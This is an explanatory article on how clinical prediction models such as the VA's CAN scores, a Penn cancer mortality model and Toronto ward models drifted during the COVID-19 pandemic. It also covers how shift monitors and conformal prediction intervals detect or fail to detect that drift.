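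The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole drop to the pandemic. The largest one-year fall in precision, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, which neither of the shorter comparisons covers. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in late March 2020, so only about a fifth of them came after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. Recorded outcomes fell by 20% from the year before. If the pandemic were the only cause, hospitalisations and deaths would have had to stop almost completely from 11 March. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in where veterans went for hospital care or in how the VA recorded it. A shorter comparison between the 2018 and 2019 scores would have helped separate slow change from sudden shock.

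Kolla and colleagues also point to marked shifts in 19 of the model's inputs, mostly between 2019 and 2020. These inputs included hospital admissions, office and telephone visits, blood tests and vital signs. Each had little influence on the score, but they argue that together the inputs mattered. To test this, they refitted the model to the 2016 records without the shifted inputs, and performance drifted as much as before. That fits the arithmetic above, since removing inputs does not correct for a fall in the outcome rate.

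They do not report results by patient group, though there are reasons to expect differences. CAN has no input for race, but List and colleagues mention a then-unpublished analysis in which the one-year death score seemed to under-identify Black veterans. Age has the most influence on that score, and Black veterans die younger on average. The pandemic also affected groups unequally. The Incidental Economist's *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Excess Mortality for US Veterans* reports that between March and December 2020 deaths were 40% above normal among Native American veterans, 32% among Black veterans and 26% among Hispanic veterans. An average over 5 million people could easily hide a larger drift in one of these groups.

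### A quality measure that stayed steady

The share of high-risk veterans with a palliative care visit was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but among those who had a visit, false positives rose from 61% to 69%. HMP Global Learning Network presents this as a sign of misallocated resources, and Parikh recommends pausing such measures when an event like COVID-19 makes them invalid.

In both years, about 6% of high-risk veterans who were hospitalized or died had a palliative care visit, compared with about 2% of the others. What changed was that the others became a larger share of the total. The figures are therefore not evidence that doctors began sending palliative care to the wrong patients. Palliative care can also help people who are not about to die, so a false positive is not necessarily a wasted visit. Parikh's concern about the measure still holds, because a manager comparing 2.9% with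 2.8% would not know that the mix of patients had changed.

### How missing care can look like good health

A model can also fail by giving sick patients low scores because nobody has examined them. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a formula starts at LP = −4 and adds:

- 1.0 for a hospital stay in the past year
- 0.8 for a low albumin result
- 0.6 for a diagnosis of heart failure recorded in the past year.

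An ill patient with all three has an LP of −1.6, which corresponds to a risk of 17%. A healthy patient with none has an LP of −4 and a risk of 1.8%.

When clinics close, the ill patient puts off a hospital stay, has no blood test and doesn't see the doctor who would have recorded the heart failure. Their LP falls to −4, the same as the healthy patient's, although their real risk is still at least 17%. The formula gives a missing test the same score as a normal result.

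Suppose a hospital has 100 such ill patients and 900 healthy ones, and sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk is 10% or more. Half of the ill patients miss their usual care.

| Illustrative figures | Normal year | Half the ill patients miss care | Their outcomes also go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of them who have the outcome | 17% | 17% | 17% |
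| Outcomes predicted | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Outcomes recorded | 33 | 33 | 25 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Recall | 51% | 25% | 34% |

The number of alerts halves, which busy staff might welcome, and each alert is as reliable as before. In the middle column, calibration shows the problem, because more patients have the outcome than the model predicted. In the last column, the patients who avoided clinics also avoid hospital when they get worse, so their outcomes are never recorded and calibration looks perfect. This can happen when the outcome is hospitalisation, but not easily when it is death.

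A ranked score such as CAN would still mark 100 patients as high-risk, filling the 50 empty places mostly with healthy people, and recall would fall to 29%. But if missing care lowered everyone's risk by the same amount, the ranking would not change.

### What the veterans' records show about this

Some features of CAN would allow this failure. It puts an unknown pulse, breathing rate or blood pressure in the same category as a normal reading. Missing blood tests have their own category, and their effect on the score depends on what a missing test indicated about a patient's risk in 2016.

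Some diagnoses also seem to have gone unrecorded. The share of veterans with recorded dementia had held at 4.2% to 4.4% for four years but dropped to 3.9% in December 2020. The share with metastatic cancer fell from 8.5% to 7.9%. The one-year scores count either disease only if it appears in the past year's records. Since these diseases rarely go away, the drops probably reflect some mix of deaths and diagnoses that nobody recorded that year.

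In the main results, however, recorded hospital admissions and deaths were 20% below CAN's prediction. They would have been above it if CAN had given many sick veterans low scores, as in the middle column of the example. The Incidental Economist reports 42,348 more deaths than expected between March and December 2020, so the lower count doesn't mean veterans were healthier. People were avoiding hospitals, which lowered the count regardless of how missing care affected the scores. A veteran with worsening heart failure who stayed at home and survived the 90 days, for example, counted as a false positive.

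Bhalla and Fawcett's results from Phoenix also offer little support. They followed 3,532 veterans in their early seventies whose one-year death scores were at least 75 in February 2019. The average score fell from 81.5 to 76.5 in the year before the pandemic, as expected in a group chosen for its high scores. After the first pandemic year it was 76.7. If missing care had made frail veterans look much healthier than other patients, the average should have kept falling. The study covers only surviving veterans at one centre, so it is weak evidence.

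The veterans' study shows that disrupted care changed the model's inputs, but it doesn't show that this change made sick people look healthy. Comparing CAN's 90-day death score with actual deaths would test this more fairly, because deaths are recorded even if the patient had stopped seeing doctors.

### Fewer prompts for cancer patients

Better evidence comes from a study that used data on deaths, *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It examined a model used at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. Shortly before an appointment, the model estimates the patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is at least 10%, the doctor gets a prompt to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care.

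The data cover 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020. The share of appointments above the 10% threshold fell from 35.0% before March 2020 to 28.2% between June and December 2020. Recall fell from 58.8% to 42.3% over the same periods, so the model came to miss more than half of the patients who died. Nobody would have noticed the drop in recall from the prompts, because there were fewer of them.

Over the same period, the share of appointments without a recent blood test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for patients without a test and 14.0% for those with one. The model assigned nearly all patients without a test about the same low risk, with the middle half of their predictions ranging only from 1.2% to 1.4%.

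The increase in missing tests explains only part of the fall in scores. It would have lowered the average prediction by about 0.9 points if the averages for patients with and without tests had each stayed the same. The overall average dropped by more than two points because patients with tests also got lower scores. These patients may have had fewer tests than usual or been healthier. The 180-day death rate fell from 7.4% to 6.4%.

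Parikh and colleagues do not report how many patients without tests died, so readers cannot tell whether 1.5% was too low for them. The recall figures also have a weakness, because the researchers calculated them from patients who appeared in only one of the two periods. The later group would mostly have been new patients, while the earlier group would have included people under treatment for years. New patients tend to have shorter records, so recall might have been lower for them even without a pandemic.

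The journal version, *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm Among Patients With Cancer*, reports that calibration and discrimination did not markedly decline, which is compatible with the fall in recall. Predicted risks and actual deaths fell by similar proportions, so the ratio between them hardly changed. But the threshold stayed at 10%, so a larger share of the patients who died had predicted risks below it. A hospital that monitored only AUROC and calibration might have missed the fall in recall.

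### Surgical patients with more tests than usual

The pandemic changed surgical records in the opposite direction. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* describes 269 models that predict death in hospital from information available before an operation. The researchers developed the models on 102,666 cases from 2014 to 2019 at one German university hospital, then tested them on patients from early 2020. The scores below are averages across the models.

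| | Validation cases, 2014–2019 | January–March 2020 | April–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| PR-AUC | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The death rate was 1.0% in both 2020 periods, so a rarer outcome cannot explain the drop in PR-AUC, though it did explain the fall in precision for veterans. Because planned operations were postponed, as in the American hospitals, the remaining patients looked riskier in their records. Staff had ordered blood in advance for 38% of them, compared with 31% in the first three months of the year, and the median number of consultations before surgery rose from two to three. The researchers warn that such models could overestimate risk and lead to patients being given high-dependency beds they don't need.

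Retraining would have required data from the pandemic itself, so the team tried three measures that a hospital could take in advance. They gave recent cases more weight, trained the model only on data from the last six months of 2019, and put all numerical inputs on a common scale. None of these measures prevented the decline.

The decline is less certain than it may appear from 269 models, because only 22 patients died in April and May and every model was tested on those same deaths. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.87 based on so few deaths has a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as the drop. The first months of 2020 also seem to have been unusually easy to predict. PR-AUC in April and May was more than two-thirds lower than in those months, but only about 40% lower than in the validation cases. An earlier study of deaths around surgery, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic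 on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, found a similar pattern, with AUROC almost unaffected in at least one type of model while the trade-off between precision and recall worsened drastically. That study also had relatively few patients from the first wave.

### Models that stayed stable

A model can remain accurate when care changes. *Stability of Suicide Risk Prediction Models During Changes in Health Care Delivery* (Simon, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) examined mental health visits at four large health systems that were introducing suicide prevention programmes. A model built on visits from 2009 to 2015 predicted self-harm about as well in visits from 2015 to 2019. Models fitted to the newer data did no better and did not identify different predictors.

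This result is comparable to CAN's stability between 2016 and 2018. It suggests that a model's performance can remain stable through several years of gradual change, even when the change is a deliberate attempt to prevent the outcome. The data end before the pandemic, so the study cannot show how a sudden loss of appointments would have affected the model's performance.

*Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* comes closer to such a test. It describes a lung cancer model that uses information available at diagnosis to predict death within a year. During the pandemic, slightly more patients had cancer that had already spread when doctors found it, and long delays before treatment became more common. In a temporal split, the model still had an AUROC of 0.84 and stayed calibrated without adjustment. Observed mortality ranged from 1.9%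 in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk to 81.8% in the tenth with the highest.

The choice of inputs may be part of the reason. A model that uses only what doctors know at diagnosis does not depend on the number of later visits or blood tests, so cancelled follow-up care cannot lower the predicted risk. But the data include only diagnosed patients, so people with lung cancer who stayed away from doctors and were never diagnosed are missing from both the predictions and the test.

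## Seven Toronto hospitals that watched for shifts without waiting for outcomes

At Michigan, nurses noticed the surge in sepsis alerts before anyone had measured the model's accuracy. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could give a similar warning by checking incoming records for changes. The study used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020.

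Their model is a neural network that processes a sequence of daily values to estimate the risk that a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. It makes a new forecast every 24 hours from 91 inputs, including blood tests, transfusions and imaging reports. The researchers trained it on records from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 and 2020. Because of this temporal split, the training data contained nothing about COVID-19.

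### Why measured accuracy comes late

If a model predicts on 1 April that a patient will survive two weeks, nobody can confirm it until 15 April. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the typical delay before outcomes became available for four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. The delay was one to three days for transfers to intensive care, three to 14 days for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Full results for a one-year forecast such as eFalls take a year.

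Rare outcomes add to the delay. Suppose 4% of patients normally die within two weeks. Among 1,000 patients, a group of hospitals would expect 40 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the risk rises by a quarter, about 50 will die, an increase that could easily be chance. Among 4,000 patients, the same rise would mean about 200 deaths instead of 160, a difference of more than three standard deviations, but collecting those outcomes takes four times as long. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians detect a decline.

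### How the monitor compares patients

The Toronto monitor compares recent patients with a reference group of earlier ones. It first runs the mortality model on both groups and keeps only the model's outputs, the predicted risks, which are much simpler than the original data of up to six days of 91 measurements per patient. This technique is called black box shift estimation because it needs only the model's outputs, not its inner workings.

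The program then compares the two sets of outputs with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Two patients with nearly the same predicted risk have a similarity close to 1, and two with very different risks have a similarity close to 0. The statistic combines three averages:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the recent group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

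If both groups come from the same population, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages within the groups are 0.80 and 0.70 and the average between them is 0.60, the result is 0.80 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.60, or 0.30.

The usual way to judge whether 0.30 could be chance is to pool all the patients, then repeatedly shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate. If three of 1,000 shuffles give 0.30 or more, the p-value is 0.003. Subasri and colleagues counted a p-value below 0.05 as a shift. They chose this combination of methods because it worked best on artificial shifts, made by adding random noise to the data or swapping inputs.

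To simulate live use, they repeated the test every day from March 2019 to August 2020 on the most recent 14 days of patients. The best threshold for triggering a model update was a p-value of 0.01. Even at that threshold, 550 daily tests would produce five or six false alarms if nothing had changed. These would tend to fall on consecutive days, because each 14-day window shares 13 days with the next.

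### Which shifts it found, and which did harm

The table gives the main results. A dash means that the main results include no separate figure for the effect on AUROC.

| Change | Shift detected? | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' sex | No | – |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more so at younger ages | – |
| Admission from a nursing home or acute care centre | Yes | – |
| Model built at academic hospitals, used at community ones | No | – |
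| Model built at community hospitals, used at academic ones | Yes | −0.05 at age 65 or over, +0.07 in younger patients |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No | – |
| Change in the number of BNP tests at one hospital | Yes | −0.26 for nervous system diseases, −0.12 for respiratory diseases |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes | −0.16 for digestive diseases, −0.12 for respiratory diseases, −0.09 for circulatory diseases |
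| COVID-19, whole period | No | – |
| COVID-19, April 2020 | Yes | – |

Troponin and BNP are blood tests used mainly for heart problems, and D-dimer is used to look for blood clots. Changes in how often doctors ordered existing tests triggered an alarm, but a new troponin test did not, perhaps because the model gave troponin little weight. The monitor compares predicted risks, not the raw records, so a laboratory can replace a test without triggering an alarm if the distribution of predicted risks stays the same.

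The losses after the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing are large. A fall of 0.26 could turn a good ranking into one close to chance. But the comparisons are between periods at one hospital, so other changes may have contributed. The paper is also inconsistent about which change came in 2015 and which in 2018.

Subasri and colleagues give standard deviations for these figures rather than confidence intervals, such as 0.04 for the fall of 0.26. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points, so the spread seems to reflect random variation in training rather than the number of patients. The true uncertainty for a single diagnosis group at one hospital is probably much larger.

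The test found no shift over the whole pandemic period, but when run on 14-day windows it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Yearly averages may have hidden a surge at the German hospitals in the same way. The test does not show why a shift occurred, so the April alarm could reflect patients with the virus, the absence of patients who were avoiding hospital, or both.

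### How much retraining recovered

Subasri and colleagues tried two remedies. One was transfer learning, in which developers train a model on data from many hospitals and then adjust it to one, often by changing only its final layer. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. Training only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at community hospitals, by 0.05. But as the researchers added more community data, the model got worse at academic hospitals, and one hospital got its best results when they left out another hospital's data.

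The paper's summary attributes part of the improvement during the pandemic to transfer learning. But the transfer learning results compare hospitals, not time periods, so they don't show that it helped during the pandemic.

The second remedy was to update the model when the monitor raised an alarm, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Under the best settings, the model was updated every 120 days with data from the previous 60 days, to allow for delays in recording outcomes. Longer training made the model worse, partly through "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it learned from earlier patients.

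During the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was reportedly 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged (standard deviation 0.02, p = 0.007). A gain this large is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than chance. Yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five diagnosis groups that the researchers highlight, on test data that included the first months of the pandemic. The published figure may be a misprint for 0.044, which would fit the other results much better.

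Even a smaller gain might be an overestimate, because the researchers tried many combinations of update interval, alarm threshold and sample size, apparently on the same 18 months they used to report the result. Updating after an alarm probably helped somewhat, but the study doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

Some of the same researchers had already tested monitors on medical images in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024). They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto, and a model that checked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

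The model's average AUROC stayed about the same when COVID-19 arrived, so tracking AUROC would not have revealed the pandemic. A monitor that applied the same MMD test to samples of 500 images, combining image features with the model's outputs, detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. When too few people were having X-rays, the researchers extended the window until they had enough images.

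The stable AUROC has a less worrying explanation, however. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, and the researchers took the correct answers from radiologists' reports. If the model and the report both marked a lung as cloudy, the model's answer counted as correct, whatever the cause. The model may have kept identifying the 14 findings well, in which case the alarm detected a new disease rather than a drop in the model's performance.

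Kore and colleagues argue that such an alarm is still useful as a prompt to re-test the model, partly because a hospital's test sample can go out of date. Suppose a model gives false alerts for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women. The measured rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the real rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%.

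They also created artificial shifts to find out how many images the monitor needed. When they increased the share of men, samples of 500 images never gave a p-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, the p-value fell below 0.05 once extra men made up 40% of the recent sample. The monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The monitor could detect COVID-19 with 500 images, presumably because the disease changed the X-rays far more than a different mix of men and women would.

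### Ignoring changes that do no harm

Users will stop paying attention to a monitor that raises too many needless alarms. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of an input that is pure noise. If its values shift, a test on the inputs may raise an alarm even though the model should perform as well as before.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that doesn't need patient outcomes. The model's last layer holds a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. From that range, D3M generates 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for a group of patients and records the largest share of patients on whom any one set disagrees with the main model. It does this 1,000 times on patients like those in the training data to learn how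 much disagreement is normal. It raises an alarm only if a new group produces more disagreement than nearly all of those runs. The method assumes that settings that fit the training data equally well will disagree more about unfamiliar patients than familiar ones.

The researchers tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that again forecast death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before mid-2017. Its performance barely changed through 2021, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups that included people over 85, performance fell sharply and D3M flagged the change. That was an extreme test, since the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older.

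The model's steady performance during the pandemic is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers assessed performance by half-year, which could hide a bad month. The share of patients who died within 14 days also rose from 3.5% in the second half of 2019 to 4.5% in the first half of 2020, and the researchers do not report whether predicted risks rose to match. If predicted risks did not rise, the model underestimated deaths by more than a fifth, even if it ranked patients as well as before.

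D3M is also less reliable with small groups of patients. On a heart disease dataset in which the model was known to fail at new hospitals, D3M raised an alarm 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20, 69% with 50 and 99% with 200.

### Monitors in hospitals in 2025 and 2026

Few hospitals seem to use anything this elaborate routinely. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI systems run with limited monitoring in radiology, which accounts for about 76% of the AI devices authorised by the US regulator. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI*, a US government research programme, aims to develop tools that detect a decline in a model's performance, find the cause and suggest or make corrections.

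*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor installed at two National Health Service trusts in Britain. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The researchers ran two commercial AI tools on 1,462 past chest X-rays, and results reached a dashboard in 20 seconds on average. For each finding, the monitor tracked how often a tool reported it, adjusted for age and sex, and raised an alarm when the evidence suggested that the odds of the tool reporting it had doubled or halved.

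It raised four such alarms at the first trust. The researchers set each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time and did not correct for the number of charts. If the two tools had 40 findings between them, with separate charts for increases and decreases, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four alarms. The platform deleted the second trust's raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it. The study shows that hospitals can install such a system, but not that its alarms are right or that it protects patients.

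Luis and colleagues also mention monitoring programmes at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. There seems to be no published trial yet of whether patients do better at hospitals with such monitors.

Simpler signals may be more practical. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing inputs and late data increased before or while calibration declined, and were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patient population were. In a model that predicts transfers to intensive care, AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, but the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. Kopanitsa found these patterns afterwards, at a single organisation, so they don't show how well a live alarm would have worked. But missing inputs are easy to count. Staff at the Pennsylvania cancer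 clinics could have seen the rise in patients without a recent blood test by counting them, without waiting 180 days for outcomes.

### What these monitors cannot catch

All the statistical monitors need groups of patients, and the Toronto system worked best with 1,000 hospital stays per test. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the seven hospitals together admitted about 86 patients a day in early 2020, so they would need about 12 days to reach 1,000. An average hospital among them would need about 12 weeks on its own.

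Data from more patients would not help predict an individual fall. While falls happen at their usual rate, nothing has shifted, so the monitor should not raise an alarm. Warning about one patient would need a different method, such as a forecast that includes an uncertainty estimate.

Monitors that don't use outcomes can also miss a change in risk that doesn't alter the records. In the earlier example, the risk of a fall doubles but the predicted risks stay the same, so MMD stays near zero however many patients the program compares. D3M misses such changes too. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that when a harmful shift does not increase the disagreement between the alternatives, D3M detects it about as rarely as it raises false alarms.

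A new vaccine could have this effect. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination would dangerously overestimate deaths afterwards. If vaccination is not among the inputs, a vaccinated patient may have the same inputs as an unvaccinated one with a much higher risk, and only a count of deaths would reveal the error.

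Retraining brings back the delay that the monitor was meant to avoid, because a hospital can train a model on new patients only after it knows their outcomes. A hospital that allowed 60 days for recording outcomes and got an alarm in early April 2020 would have had to wait until June to train on April's patients. If a wave of infections lasts ten weeks, most of its patients will have received forecasts from the old model.

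There would also be little new data. At the admission and death rates in Nguyen and colleagues' data, all seven hospitals together would record about 5,000 patients and 230 deaths in 60 days, and only some of those deaths would be from the new disease.

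## Forecasts that state their own uncertainty

Monitoring that compares groups of patients cannot warn a doctor that one patient's forecast may be wrong. Some models are designed to give this warning by attaching a range of likely values to each forecast, or by withholding the forecast when a patient's data are unlike the model's training data. This is hard to do for an external event because the warning has to come before the event happens.

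### Thirty futures averaged into one

DT-GPT forecasts a patient's test results over the coming hours, weeks or months. Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues built it by training a medical language model further on patient histories written out as text (*Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins*, 2025). For each patient, DT-GPT generates 30 possible futures and averages them at every time point into one forecast.

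The table gives the average errors in standard deviations, so that different tests are comparable.

| Patients | What the model forecasts | Repeating the last value | Best competing model | DT-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,496 with lung cancer | Six blood measures, up to 13 weeks ahead | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 35,131 in intensive care | Two vital signs and magnesium, 24 hours ahead | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
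| 1,140 in an Alzheimer's study | Three cognitive scores, up to 24 months ahead | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

DT-GPT had the lowest error on all three datasets, though by small margins. But averaging the 30 futures can hide a rare, sharp change. Suppose a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, stays at 11 g/dL in 27 of the futures and drops to 7 in the other three. If the drops come in the same week, the average that week is 10.6, a slight dip. If they come in different weeks, the average never goes below 10.8. A doctor who sees only the average will not know that one future in ten contained a dangerous drop.

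Scoring models by their average error encourages this. The mean has the smallest expected squared error of any single forecast. The median, which minimises the absolute error used in the table, would be 11, which doesn't show the drop at all.

DT-GPT was poor at predicting extreme values. Its AUROC was 0.793 for haemoglobin below the normal range but 0.506, close to chance, for critically low levels (under 7.5 g/dL). For high white blood cell counts its AUROC was 0.578, worse than repeating the last value (0.616). Makarov and colleagues think the model probably did poorly on critically low haemoglobin because only 1.2% of values were that low. Their data preparation may also have contributed, because they removed values more than three standard deviations from the mean and clipped the extremes that remained.

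They also calculated that picking, in hindsight, the one of DT-GPT's 30 futures that best matched what happened would have cut its error on the lung cancer data by 26%, to 0.40. This shows that some of the individual futures were closer to the truth than the average, but not that anyone could have known which ones in advance. With 30 futures to choose from, one can be close by chance.

The spread of the 30 futures is probably more useful. Makarov and colleagues observe that large errors often occurred when a patient's futures differed widely, so a wide spread could serve as a warning. They suggest that a second language model or a human expert could choose the most realistic future. That might preserve a sharp change caused by the disease or its treatment, but it would not help with accidents, because an expert would rarely consider a broken cheekbone the most realistic future for a patient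 with kidney disease.

### Good coverage with weak forecasts

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true outcome with a stated frequency, such as 95% of the time. It keeps some of the information that an average discards. Its coverage is how often the range actually contains the true outcome.

*PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (Nie, Chang and colleagues, 2026) forecast six vital signs up to six hours ahead for intensive-care patients in Boston. Its 95% intervals contained 95.8% of the measured values. But in the paper's example of a patient with a typical level of error, the forecast drifted back toward the average while blood pressure was changing abruptly. Across the test set, the model got the direction of change right only 45% of the time.

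About 9,700 measurements, or 4.2%, fell outside the intervals. The overall coverage of 95.8% would be the same whether these misses were spread evenly over time or clustered in the hours when blood pressure collapsed. Clustering would make the intervals less reliable when doctors most needed them. Average errors were about 5% larger in the 24 hours before the adverse event recorded in the dataset, which suggests at least some clustering.

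An interval can also have good coverage because it is very wide. Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025), in *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, used spinal fluid proteins, age and other facts known at a first visit to forecast how fast a patient's dementia score would worsen. The forecasts explained only 5.6% of the variation in the rate of decline, but the 95% intervals contained the true rate for 94.6% of patients. The researchers argue that these well-calibrated intervals are the main contribution of this part of their work, and point out that no model limited to first-visit data can predict later illnesses or treatments.

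The paper illustrates the benefit with a doctor who tells a patient to expect a decline of 0.5 points a year, and plausibly between 0.2 and 0.8. The model's intervals were much wider, at 2.98 points on average. Centred on 0.5, an interval of that width runs from about −1.0 to 2.0, or from clear improvement to rapid decline. The model explains so little of the variation that an interval ignoring the patient's own data would be only about 3% wider. The model is right to report so much uncertainty, but a patient learns little from such a wide interval.

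### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors the model has already made. It works with almost any model and, as *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) explains, requires no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on one group of patients.
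2. Forecast the outcomes of n other patients whose outcomes are already known, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and find the one with rank r = (n + 1) × target coverage, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, add that error to the forecast and subtract it from the forecast to get the two ends of the interval.

With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, r is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 14 mmHg and the forecast for a patient's blood pressure is 120 mmHg, the interval runs from 106 to 134 mmHg.

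This works because, if the new patient is like the earlier ones, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 past errors. The outcome lies inside the interval if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 in 100. With only eight past errors, r would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 patients is equally likely, so being last tells us nothing about how large the forecast error for that patient will be. This is reasonable when researchers randomly split patients from the same years. It fails when the first 99 came to hospital in 2019 and the 100th arrives during a pandemic, because the error for the new patient is then more likely to be among the largest.

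### Accidents within a 90% guarantee

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all patients. Suppose 5% of patients have an accident and their outcomes always fall outside the interval. Coverage can still be 90% if the interval is slightly too wide for the other patients and contains 94.7% of their outcomes (0.90/0.95). If the share of patients who have an accident then rises to 20% and the interval stays the same, coverage falls to 76%.

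| Per 1,000 patients | 5% have accidents | 20% have accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an accident | 50 | 200 |
| Of these, outcome inside the interval | 0 | 0 |
| Other patients | 950 | 800 |
| Of these, outcome inside the interval | 900 | 758 |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 76% |

In the first column, the method achieves its intended 90% coverage, but its intervals miss the outcome of every patient who has an accident. In the second, a hospital could restore 90% coverage by recalculating the interval width from recent errors, but it would have to wait for the outcomes, and the new intervals might be too wide to be useful. To reach 90% when a fifth of patients have accidents, the intervals must contain the outcomes of half the patients who have one. Suppose the forecast is a hospital stay of five days, ordinary errors rarely exceed three days, and the median error after an accident is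 14 days. The interval then grows from 2–8 days to 0–19 days for every patient, including the 80% who have no accident.

Real forecasts show the same unevenness in a milder form. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) compares several methods of forecasting length of stay in Swiss intensive care units. One had the right coverage overall, but its intervals contained too many outcomes when the predicted stay was short and too few when it was long. Other methods, including one that sets the interval width separately for different ranges of predicted stay, corrected this.

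Separate widths help only if staff can tell which group a patient belongs to when they make the forecast. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) grouped intensive-care patients by whether their records contained a particular measurement, then forecast deaths in hospital. For an outcome like this, conformal prediction gives a set containing "dies", "survives", both or neither, instead of an interval. In tests across US hospitals with the simplest of three models, grouping reduced the average coverage error in the worst-served group from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points.

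But when the researchers looked at each hospital separately, the benefit shrank for all three models and reversed for one. This is partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out when hospitals are pooled. For example, two hospitals of equal size with 84% and 96% coverage average exactly the 90% target.

Grouping patients cannot solve the problem of accidents, because nobody knows beforehand which patients will have one. Methods that forecast a set of possible answers can also fail for an entire group. If 5% of patients die, a method that answers only "survives" for everyone has 95% coverage but misses every death.

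### Coverage after a real change in patients

The largest drop in coverage on health records comes from a small study of chronic kidney disease. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) built five models using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. Against a target of 90%, coverage was 80% to 98% on other patients from Vellore but only 21% to 25% in Boston.

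The answers gave little sign that they were unreliable. One model gave a single, definite answer for all 97 Boston patients, and 76% of those answers were wrong. Its coverage, 23.7%, equaled the share of patients with kidney disease, as would happen if it had diagnosed the disease in everyone. Another model returned an empty set for 53% of patients, which a careful user could read as a warning, but about half of its remaining answers were wrong.

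This was a harsh test because kidney disease was much more common in the Vellore data (62.5%) than in the Boston data, which also lacked seven of the 24 inputs. Eniolade filled those in with typical values from Vellore. The study therefore shows that coverage can fail badly, but it can't be used to estimate how badly coverage usually fails.

Coverage can also fall short in less extreme conditions. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, which classifies pancreatic tumours, four conformal methods had a 95% coverage target on patients from a different cohort. None got above about 85%, even though some included a correction for the shift between cohorts.

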